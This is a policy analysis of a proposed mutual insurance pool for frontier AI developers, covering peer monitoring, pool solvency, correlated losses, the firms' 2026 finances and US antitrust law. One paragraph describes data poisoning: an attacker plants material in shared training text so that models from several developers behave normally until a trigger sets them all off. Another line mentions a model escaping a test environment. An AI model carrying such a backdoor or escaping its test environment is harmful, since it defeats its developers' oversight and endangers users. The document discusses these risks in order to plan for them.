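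### Which of these conditions apply to frontier AI

In the industries where rivals monitored one another, they shared costs and also belonged to an organisation that had the right to inspect each member, and a member that refused to cooperate had something to lose.

| | Nuclear operators | Insurers in guaranty funds | Law firms in mutuals | Frontier developers today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do rivals share a bill? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
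| Does a body they control examine each of them? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What can a member lose by refusing? | Its insurance, and possibly its licence | Nothing, as nobody asks | Its place in the mutual | Nothing, as nobody asks |
| Do members compete for the same customers? | Very little at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could one failure close the industry? | Yes | No | No | Possibly |

Frontier developers have one clear advantage in being so few. INPO's president could gather 26 chief executives in a private room, and the leaders of the main AI developers could fit around a table. The developers could also agree by contract to set up the inspector they lack, or a law could require one.

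Other differences would be harder to remove. In a presentation on INPO, Ellis listed what had made self-policing easier for nuclear power than for other industries: a single accident had transformed the industry, and operators served separate regions, competed less, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. None of this is true of frontier AI, except that developers build their models in broadly similar ways.

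The National Commission had similar doubts about oil companies but still recommended a safety institute for them. It warned that they used more varied technology than nuclear operators, might not want competitors to see it, and would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. It thought the government could help by making membership a condition of drilling in federal waters. Trout's insurance mandate would put similar pressure on AI developers, who do not yet need a federal licence that an agency could revoke.

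Competition may be the most important difference between nuclear power and AI. When operators founded INPO, regulators set most electricity prices, so a company gained little by running a plant that ought to be shut. Taylor and Wolak worry that wholesale markets have changed this. During a 2011 shortage in Texas, the price reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, about 75 times the usual amount, and its owner would have a strong reason to postpone a repair. Such prices rarely last long, but a developer racing to release the best model may face a comparable temptation for years. INPO's performance index kept rising as these markets spread, which is somewhat reassuring, but INPO was well established by then. An AI inspector would have to win developers' cooperation while they were already racing.

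It is less clear whether AI developers share the nuclear industry's fear of closure. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), thinks the largest AI firms increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another, and urges them to follow the nuclear example before an accident forces them to. The comparison works if the public would turn against every developer after one disaster. But it fails if governments come to see AI, like banking, as essential to the economy, because each developer could then expect the industry to survive a rival's disaster and might even hope to take over the rival's customers.

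A disaster might create that fear, but cooperation that begins after a disaster doesn't always last. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, oil companies promised to pay for research into cleaning up spills, partly through a joint nonprofit. The National Commission found that they soon forgot these promises, and that the industry was badly unprepared when BP's well blew out in 2010. The pooled research that Trout expects from a developers' mutual could lapse in the same way. INPO has lasted much longer, probably in part because it is linked to the operators' insurance. A company that lost interest in INPO would still need cover from NEIL.

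A system that depends on shared reputation can also miss new companies. Many new reactor firms have joined INPO's programme for suppliers or talk to it in other ways. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO has had little communication with some of the others, many of which are developing very small reactors. A newcomer could damage the reputation that established companies have spent decades building. A small AI company can reach the frontier much faster than anyone can build a reactor, so an AI pool would need a rule that brought new developers in before they released a dangerous model.

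## Could a handful of developers pay for a catastrophe?

Peer monitoring can only make a catastrophe less likely, so a developers' pool would also need the money to pay for one. Some members would be among the richest companies in the world, but the pool would have very few members.

### Why a small pool needs more money per member

Suppose every member of a pool has a 1% chance in any year of causing a $10 billion loss, and that the losses are independent. Each member's average cost is $100 million a year, however many members there are. But the pool must also be able to cover bad years, which requires much more money per member in a small pool than in a large one. The figures below show how much pools of different sizes would need to meet every claim in at least 99 years out of 100.

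| Members | Average number of losses a year | Losses the pool must be able to pay in one year | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | $2 billion |
| 95 | 0.95 | 4 | $421 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 124 | $124 million |

Members of the largest pool need about 1.25 times their average yearly cost, while members of the smallest pool need 20 times theirs.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would make a pool of five. The nuclear pool covers 95 reactors, though only a few dozen companies own them, and the P&I clubs insure tens of thousands of ships. A reactor or ship has much less than a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss, but using the same odds for all three pools shows the effect of size alone.

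### One flaw, several claims

The table overstates the developers' ability to pay, because their losses may not be independent. Suppose half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all five share. The pool's average cost hardly changes. But the chance that all five each cause a $10 billion loss in the same year, leaving the pool owing $50 billion, rises from one in ten billion to about one in 200.

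A standard formula shows how much protection this takes away. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' losses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always happen together), n members spread risk only as well as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.5, so the five developers spread risk only as well as 1.7 independent members would. Recruiting more would hardly help, since even a thousand developers would spread it only as well as two independent members.

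Developers could share a flaw in several ways. They train their models on much of the same text from the internet. Trout and colleagues describe data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in that text so that a model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. If several developers collected the same planted material, the attacker could set off all their models at once. Developers also rent computers from the same few cloud companies, copy one another's training methods and rely on similar safety tests. Agents built by different developers increasingly interact, which could cause a disaster that leads to claims against several companies. There have been no catastrophes from which to estimate ρ, so any figure is a guess.

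When one flaw strikes every developer equally, sharing the bills achieves nothing, as in the earlier example of Afroze's three pools.

### What the developers have

The leading developers are much richer than they were in 2025, when Trout asked which of them a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt.

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Operating result for those months | Market value, autumn 2026 |
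|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion profit | about $3.6 trillion |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | about $1.8 billion profit (adjusted) | $1.3 trillion to $1.75 trillion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | about $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | $1.25 trillion |

Alphabet's results come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its market value in the table is the share price just after those results multiplied by about 12.3 billion shares, the number implied by its profit per share. OpenAI's revenue and loss come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its value is the price in a funding round it was completing in November.

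Anthropic has two values because reporters gave different figures after its first day on the stock market. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives the lower figure, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives the higher one. Both use a closing price of about $97 a share, so the reporters must have counted different numbers of shares. ABC News also values SpaceX, which owns xAI, at about $1.95 trillion, but that figure includes its rocket and satellite businesses.

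Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from its own cash, so the doubt Trout raised in 2025 applies mainly to OpenAI and smaller developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. That sale raised another $81.3 billion, though part of it went to existing shareholders selling their own shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's business also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

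However, the developers have already promised much of their money to others. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on data centres and equipment between July and September than its operations brought in. In the same three months it raised about $41 billion by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, which also shows how easily it can raise money in normal times.

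### Losses of $2 billion, $50 billion and $1 trillion

Assume that five developers share every loss equally and have no reinsurance.

| Loss | Each member's share | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $400 million | 0.3% of Anthropic's cash before it went public |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | OpenAI's revenue for three months |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | OpenAI's revenue for five years |

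The members could easily cover the smallest loss, $2 billion. If they had each paid the $160 million premium from the earlier example, they would owe a call of $240 million. Alphabet or Anthropic could pay the full amount alone, so a mutual this size is useful to them mainly because it would impose safety conditions on their rivals.

A $50 billion loss split equally among the five developers would strain OpenAI, the weakest member. Alphabet's $10 billion share would take a quarter of three months' operating profit, and Anthropic's would take 8% of its cash. OpenAI had just raised $11 billion in the first part of its funding round, but at its recent rate of loss that money would last about three months even if it owed the pool nothing. If OpenAI couldn't pay, the other four would owe $12.5 billion each, which they could probably find. But a pool that depends on equal shares can raise only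 five times what its weakest member can afford.

Under Friedman's simplest rule, the other developers pay only what the responsible developer cannot, so the rule would matter most for disasters caused by smaller developers. If Anthropic caused a $50 billion loss, it could pay the full amount itself, and its rivals would owe nothing. If a sixth developer with only $5 billion caused the same loss, the other five would owe $9 billion each.

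A $1 trillion loss would be too large for the pool, even though the developers look rich enough to pay. Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are together worth at least $8 trillion, so the loss is about an eighth of their value, but they would have to turn that value into cash. Anthropic would need to find $200 billion, about the same as its cash and the proceeds of its share sale combined. The whole pool would need as much as 12 share sales of that size, and Anthropic's was the largest in history. If OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt and paid nothing, the other three members would owe $333 billion each, more than two years of Alphabet's operating profit. An unlimited call could then ruin them as well, which is a strong reason to cap what each member can owe.

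### The call arrives on the worst possible day

Technology companies can lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value without any disaster. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% on the evening of October 28, after its revenue and profits disappointed investors, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. That was a loss of about $420 billion. Anthropic's value fell by $260 billion between noon and the close on its first day of trading.

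An AI catastrophe would probably do far more damage, and to every developer at once. Suppose OpenAI had to sell new stock to pay its $10 billion share of a $50 billion loss. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would give up less than 1% of the company. If the disaster had cut its valuation by 90%, it would give up about 7%, and it would also have to persuade investors to keep covering its operating losses. They might well refuse if governments were discussing whether to shut the industry down.

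The developers' finances are also directly linked. Alphabet owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX. Its stakes in these and other companies gained $99 billion between April and June 2026, then lost $8.7 billion in the next three months. A disaster at Anthropic would therefore leave Alphabet poorer just as it had to help pay for the damage. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of what other firms owe for data centres and power equipment, and must pay if the data centres' tenants cannot (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). If some of those tenants are AI companies, Alphabet could have to pay both its share of the damage and their debts in the same month.

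Anthropic has also made open-ended promises to cover other parties' losses. Sellers notes that the company's prospectus discloses these uncapped indemnities. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies stopped selling its models after an accident, Anthropic would lose income it was counting on to pay its call.

### Securing the call

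A mutual could make its members set money aside in advance. This is the safest method and the most expensive. If a developer put $10 billion into the fund and could have earned five percentage points more a year by investing it in its own business, the arrangement would cost it $500 million a year. The mutual should hold its reserves in government bonds, because an ordinary share fund could lose much of its value in the disaster being insured. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT.

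A letter of credit is cheaper. A bank promises to pay the call if the member doesn't, even if the member is bankrupt, and then tries to recover the money from the member. At a fee of 1% a year, a $10 billion guarantee would cost $100 million a year. But banks usually issue these letters for a year at a time, and a bank that heard rumours of trouble might decline to renew, so the mutual would need the right to demand the full amount as soon as a bank refused. Five developers would need $50 billion of letters between them, from banks that may already have lent heavily for data centres.

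The law could instead let the mutual collect before other creditors when a member goes bankrupt. Say a failed developer has $20 billion of assets and owes $100 billion, including a $10 billion call from the mutual. If all creditors rank equally, each recovers 20%, and the mutual gets $2 billion. If the mutual ranks first, it gets the full $10 billion and the others recover 11%. Until a member failed, the only cost to members would be that lenders charged them more. Only Congress could create such a priority. Victims would still wait, because bankruptcies take years. The priority would also be worth little if the developer had already pledged its data centres and chips to lenders, unless the law put the mutual ahead of those lenders as well.

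The last method is to let members pay over several years, as reactor owners may. A $10 billion call would become five annual payments of $2 billion, each about 5% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. The mutual could pay victims sooner by borrowing against the instalments, but lenders would agree only if they expected the members to stay in business.

Even $1 trillion looks possible if developers pay in instalments. Over 20 years it comes to $50 billion a year, or $10 billion for each of five fast-growing companies, and courts would take years to settle the claims anyway. But victims would then depend on the industry that caused the disaster prospering for another 20 years. Reactor owners sell electricity, which people still need after an accident. After an AI disaster, a government might suspend the sale of AI models altogether, which would stop the instalments.

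A sensible mutual would combine these methods, using cash for the first few billion dollars and letters of credit for most of the rest. Instalments alone are too unreliable to back the cover that victims need most.

### Google, start-ups and outsiders

Equal shares are simple but unrelated to what each member can afford. Shares based on revenue reflect ability to pay but not risk. Alphabet takes in 83% of the combined revenue of Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would owe $41.3 billion of a $50 billion loss, while Anthropic would owe $5.4 billion and OpenAI $3.2 billion. Yet most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Alphabet would in effect be insuring its competitors, so it would have good reason to prefer a captive insurer.

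Shares based on risk, as Friedman proposes, are fairer and give developers a better incentive to reduce risk. But a small company with a dangerous model could owe far more than it has. The mutual could require each member to secure the most it could be called on to pay before training a frontier model. A start-up worth $5 billion might then have to find a bank or a rich investor to guarantee its share. That is a barrier to new companies, but if a start-up couldn't find a guarantor, the other members would end up paying its share.

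The mutual should also require parent companies to sign. A parent is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts, so if only xAI joined, the mutual might have no claim on the rest of SpaceX.

Some dangerous developers would not belong to the pool at all. An open-weight developer publishes its model's trained values so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot later withdraw the model or see who is using it, and may earn little from it. A premium based on revenue or number of customers would therefore be too low, and a claim could arrive years after the developer had left the pool or closed. The mutual would have to charge for those later years in advance, when the developer released the model.

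Foreign developers are harder still to include, because a court may be unable to collect damages from a company whose assets are all in another country. If American developers had to cover the unpaid damages, they would be insuring a rival they had no power to inspect. Otherwise, the victims might receive nothing. American reactor owners were not charged for Fukushima, since the Price-Anderson pool covers only American plants. A government could require foreign developers to join before selling in its market, much as ports require ships to carry proof of insurance and can detain them. But this would be harder to enforce if people could download the developer's model, since downloads are hard to block.

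A disaster caused by someone outside the pool could hurt the pool even if its members owed nothing. Their share prices would fall along with everyone else's, and banks and reinsurers might refuse to renew credit lines and coverage.

### A tower with the state at the top

For losses too large for the developers, Trout and colleagues sketch a coverage tower, in which several payers each cover one layer of a loss. In their hypothetical tower, a developers' mutual and other private capital would pay first for an AI catastrophe, and the government would cover the rest. The other private capital could come from reinsurers and catastrophe bonds, though Trout and colleagues do not expect much from the bonds, which provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

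They call the layer sizes illustrative and leave a fuller treatment to a later paper. For example, the mutual might pay the first $20 billion, other private capital the next $10 billion, and the state everything above that.

| Loss | Mutual | Other private capital | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $970 billion |

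The state would pay 97% of the largest loss, and doubling both private layers would only reduce that to 94%. Trout and colleagues argue that the public already carries this risk, because no government can credibly promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help, and developers can take risks in the expectation that it will step in. If the government commits itself beforehand, it can ask for something in return, such as security requirements, more openness or a premium. If the $1 trillion loss had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a fair premium for the state's layer would be $970 million a year, or $194 million for each of five developers. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons, which no private evaluator could produce.

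Even a tower that paid every valid claim would leave most of the economic harm uncovered. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage and then erases several trillion dollars of economic output as businesses stop using AI and insurers withdraw cover. Courts rarely award damages for that kind of general slowdown. But a reliable tower might reduce the slowdown if it kept insurers from withdrawing in a panic.

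The mutual's own layer could plausibly be about $20 billion now. Each of five members would owe at most $4 billion, which even OpenAI could probably secure with cash and a letter of credit. That layer would be larger than the nuclear industry's $16.3 billion and at least twice what the P&I clubs could raise for one claim. It might grow to $50 billion with several years of reserves, or with larger contributions from the richest members. If it grew much beyond that, the mutual would depend on its members selling shares or borrowing in the middle of a crisis.

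A single flaw might affect every member, so the $20 billion would have to cover all the claims it caused. The mutual could therefore safely promise each developer at most $4 billion, twice the minimum in Trout's mandate. If it promised each of them the full $20 billion, it would be relying on their disasters to happen one at a time.

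## Would a developers' pool break US antitrust law?

Most of what a developers' pool needs to do is probably legal under US antitrust law if its members are careful. The law treats some agreements between competitors as crimes and allows many others. A pool's members compete for the same customers, yet they would set a common price, see one another's confidential records and decide whose models were safe enough to insure. Making cover depend on delaying a model would carry the most legal risk, but it may also matter most for safety.

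### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, called per se violations, without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

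Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff still wins if a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

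Courts do not easily count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. It argued that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Trout's main reason for wanting a mutual is that competition makes developers careless, which is close to the engineers' argument. The mutual's lawyers would do better to argue that it provides cover nobody else will sell.

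Courts can fine a company $100 million or more for breaking antitrust law and imprison executives for up to ten years, though prosecutors reserve criminal charges for flagrant cases such as price-fixing. Customers can sue for three times what they lost. If an unlawful delay cost each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month for six months, they would lose $600 million and the damages would be $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one developer, which would have no right to make the others pay their shares.

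Owning an insurer together would not protect the developers from a conspiracy claim. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), 32 football teams licensed their logos through a company they jointly owned, and argued that they therefore acted as a single company, which cannot conspire with itself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the teams were still separate businesses with their own interests. Developers that sat on the board of a mutual would be in the same position.

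Shared residual liability initially raises less of an antitrust problem, because a developer that pays a charge imposed by statute has not agreed to anything with its rivals. But Friedman hopes the charge will lead developers to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply to those agreements.

### Five things a pool might do

Joint premiums are fairly easy to defend because members of a mutual pool their capital and share the risk of loss. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Arizona doctors for agreeing on maximum fees, but it distinguished them from competitors who share capital and risk in this way.

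A premium could still weaken competition in the market for AI. Suppose a mutual charges its five members $1 a month for each of their users. Claims and expenses average 10 cents a user, and the mutual splits the other 90 cents equally among the members. A developer that wins one more user pays $1 and gets back 18 cents, so the user costs it 82 cents a month, about eight times the claims and expenses that user adds. All five would have less reason to cut prices. If the mutual instead returned the surplus in proportion to what each member had paid, the extra user would cost 10 cents. Trout favors premiums based on deployment partly because they would slow expansion, and a plaintiff could quote that as evidence of an agreement to limit output.

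Competitors may also share information, unless it is likely to help them coordinate prices or output. They can fairly safely share how a model escaped a test environment, but not a planned release date or subscription price. Safety work tends to involve both kinds of information, because an inspector who tests an unreleased model learns what it can do and roughly when it will go on sale.

Federal agencies once gave hospitals a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and costs. An independent body had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none with more than 25% of the total. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Frontier developers could not have met it anyway for figures weighted by deployments, because the three largest have over 80% of deployments, so at least one must have more than 25%.

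Developers are already cautious about antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made the forum's members careful even about discussing how to detect Chinese distillation of their models, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He said they had not discussed how to counter it. The article's writers helped develop a bill that would exempt such talks, so they have an interest in showing that the fear is serious. But if company lawyers hesitate over discussing a shared threat, they will hesitate more before letting a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

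Setting conditions of cover resembles setting an industry standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. Problems arise when competitors use a safety standard against a rival. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel had begun selling a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the leading manufacturer sat on the engineering society's boiler committee and helped draft a letter to the society asking about such devices. The committee's chairman sent a reply implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leadership had not approved the reply.

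*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, decided six years later, involved makers of steel electrical conduit who had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The manufacturers said that burning plastic gave off poisonous fumes. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. Neither case prevents competitors from writing safety standards together, but both make it risky to let them decide about a particular rival's product. Trout's plan to borrow engineers from the developers would need rules that kept those engineers out of such decisions.

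Whether a pool can legally refuse a rival depends on how badly the rival needs to join. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a cooperative of office-supply shops had not automatically broken antitrust law by expelling a member without a hearing, because nothing showed that a shop needed the cooperative to compete. Courts would probably be as lenient with a voluntary AI mutual. Under Trout's mandate, however, a developer that could neither join the mutual nor use a captive might have to stop operating, so a court would be much more suspicious of a refusal.

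A pool required by the government could still break antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, and would not give the dealer a reason. Federal law made the exchange responsible for policing its members, but the Supreme Court still found that it had broken antitrust law, partly because no agency could review its decision. A compulsory mutual should therefore publish its admission rules, give reasons when it refuses a developer, and allow an appeal to someone outside the board. A joint underwriting association that had to accept any developer the mutual turned away would further reduce the antitrust risk.

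The last act, making cover depend on a delay, could take two forms. In the first, B's new model fails a safety test, and the mutual's underwriters refuse to cover it until it passes. B has to wait, but A, C, D and E can release their own models whenever they like, so this looks like ordinary underwriting. In the second, the other four agree to hold back their models until B is ready, so that nobody gains from B's delay. That is an agreement to limit output, and a court might condemn it without considering the safety benefits. Just Security describes the same danger in agreements to release powerful models only to trusted customers at first.

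The US government has treated a shared slowdown as illegal before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution-control equipment. They had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without a trial, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. Unlike the carmakers' alleged conspiracy, a slowdown by AI developers would delay a danger rather than a safeguard. That is a large moral difference, but it is less clear that it is a legal one after *Professional Engineers*.

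### The exemption for insurance

Insurance companies have their own antitrust exemption. For decades they had set prices together through rating bureaus, believing that federal antitrust law did not apply to them, but the Supreme Court decided in 1944 that it did. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts conduct that is part of the "business of insurance", is regulated by state law, and does not involve boycott, coercion or intimidation. Congress ended the exemption for health insurers in 2021, but liability insurers still have it.

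The exemption covers the business of insurance, not everything an insurer does. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), pharmacies sued over contracts that Blue Shield of Texas had made with other pharmacies to supply its policyholders with medicine at agreed prices. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the contracts were not the business of insurance because they lowered what Blue Shield paid for medicine but did not spread risk.

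*Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982) is a closer match for a developers' mutual. An insurer had asked a committee of practising chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments were necessary and their fees reasonable. One whose bills the committee had reviewed claimed that this was a scheme to fix prices. The Supreme Court considered three questions:

- whether the practice transfers or spreads the policyholder's risk
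- whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder
- whether only companies in the insurance industry take part.

The committee failed on all three. The policy had transferred the risk before the committee met, and the committee's members were the chiropractor's competitors, not insurers.

The peer review of accidents that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose is much like that committee's work, because engineers from rival developers would judge a member's conduct after a loss on behalf of an insurer. Inspections before a loss have a better claim to the exemption, because the mutual would use them to set premiums. Members of a mutual are also its policyholders, which brings their dealings closer to the relationship the Court described. But the engineers would still work for AI companies. If peer review fell outside the exemption, it could still be legal, and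 a court would judge it under the ordinary rules for agreements between competitors.

A joint underwriting association would pass the third test more easily, because its members are insurance companies. That gives governments a modest antitrust reason to prefer the association, which Trout regards as second best.

Boycotts lose the exemption even when they are part of the business of insurance. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), 19 states accused American insurers and London reinsurers of forcing changes to the standard policy for business liability, including the removal of most pollution cover. The Supreme Court held that a joint refusal to sell a policy except on certain terms is not a boycott, because the insurers are bargaining over that policy. It becomes a boycott if they also refuse unrelated business to get those terms.

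The distinction would help a developers' mutual, which could refuse to cover a model until its developer ran certain tests. But the mutual could not safely threaten to cancel cover for the developer's older, tested models. If Google were a member and stopped renting computing power to a developer that ignored the mutual's conditions, that would look very much like a boycott.

The exemption therefore protects joint premiums and policy terms quite well. It gives little protection to the common timetable in the earlier example, under which A, C, D and E wait for B. The developers would be agreeing about the sale of AI models, and including that agreement in an insurance policy would not make it the business of insurance.

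### Forming the insurer

The Liability Risk Retention Act, which Congress passed during a shortage of liability insurance in 1986, already makes it fairly easy to set up a mutual of this kind. It lets businesses with similar liability risks form a jointly owned insurer called a risk retention group. The group needs a full licence in only one state and can then insure its members throughout the country, free of most other states' insurance rules. It may cover only liability to others, so it could not insure a developer's data centres against damage. It also cannot join state guaranty funds, so victims could not claim from one if the group failed.

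The Act forbids a group from excluding a business solely to give its members a competitive advantage. The word "solely" makes this a weak protection, because members can nearly always cite a safety concern as well.

The Act does not exempt a group from antitrust law either. The group would have to rely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, whose exemption requires state regulation. In 1960 the Supreme Court decided that Nebraska's regulation of an insurer based there did not prevent federal regulators from acting on the insurer's advertising in other states. A plaintiff in California could argue by analogy that a licence from Vermont, where many of these groups are based, does not exempt a group's conduct in California. Courts usually require very little state regulation, so the argument might fail, but developers would probably want the question settled before they put in $20 billion.

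Courts would look much harder at a pool of AI developers than at the similar arrangement among American nuclear operators. The operators' inspection body, INPO, and their mutual, NEIL, have both operated since 1980, and no major antitrust ruling appears to have challenged NEIL's use of INPO's grades. But the operators barely competed at first, so their cooperation could do little harm to competition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than NEIL, decides whether a new reactor may start. AI developers compete for the same customers and would influence when their rivals' products reached the market.

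### The dispute over a slowdown

These questions became a public argument in September 2026, over a proposed joint slowdown rather than a mutual insurer. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to jointly slow their most advanced work. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

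The companies disagreed about the law. Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before it began. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety. The comparison supports sharing lessons from accidents better than a joint slowdown, since airlines share those lessons without agreeing to fly less.

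Officials were hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Ferguson thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors, but said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which the largest companies should get an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later called the request "moat-digging", and that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about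 a broad exemption.

On September 18, four chatbot subscribers from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California, accusing them of publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The plaintiffs want to represent all the companies' paying subscribers in the country, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI research. They do not object to a developer slowing down on its own, or to developers asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

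No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In a 2007 case against telephone companies, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. When executives praise a rival's essay on social media, it is not clear that they have agreed to do anything. The plaintiffs will also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost money as a result.

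Members of a mutual could not use the first of these defences, because their agreement would be in writing. A plaintiff could prove it by quoting the conditions of cover. But a court could also read the reasons for each condition and see how narrow it was, so written conditions may be better for the developers than a vague public promise to go slower.

### Would careful cooperation need an exemption?

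Friedman thinks that agreements made genuinely to promote safety would plausibly survive the rule of reason, but would add an explicit exemption to the statute to remove doubt. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is similarly optimistic, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that current law gives developers more room for collective safety work than the dispute suggests. Just Security is more pessimistic, and warns that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

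Friedman and *Just Security* are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Friedman means audits, common practices and shared tools for keeping models under control, while *Just Security* warns mainly about coordinated delays and limited releases. Friedman's optimism is reasonable for the first group but hard to defend for the second.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts in November about coordinated rollouts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might forbid courts to trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts or say how many replied, so the replies illustrate the arguments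 but don't measure professional opinion.

Other critics distrust the developers' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Ferguson's suspicion is more useful here because it applies even more strongly to Trout's plan than to Amodei's. Trout wants the government to impose an expensive requirement on developers and also encourage the established ones to cooperate. At the earlier price of $160 million a year for $2 billion of cover, the premium would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue, but 32% of revenue for a start-up with $500 million a year.

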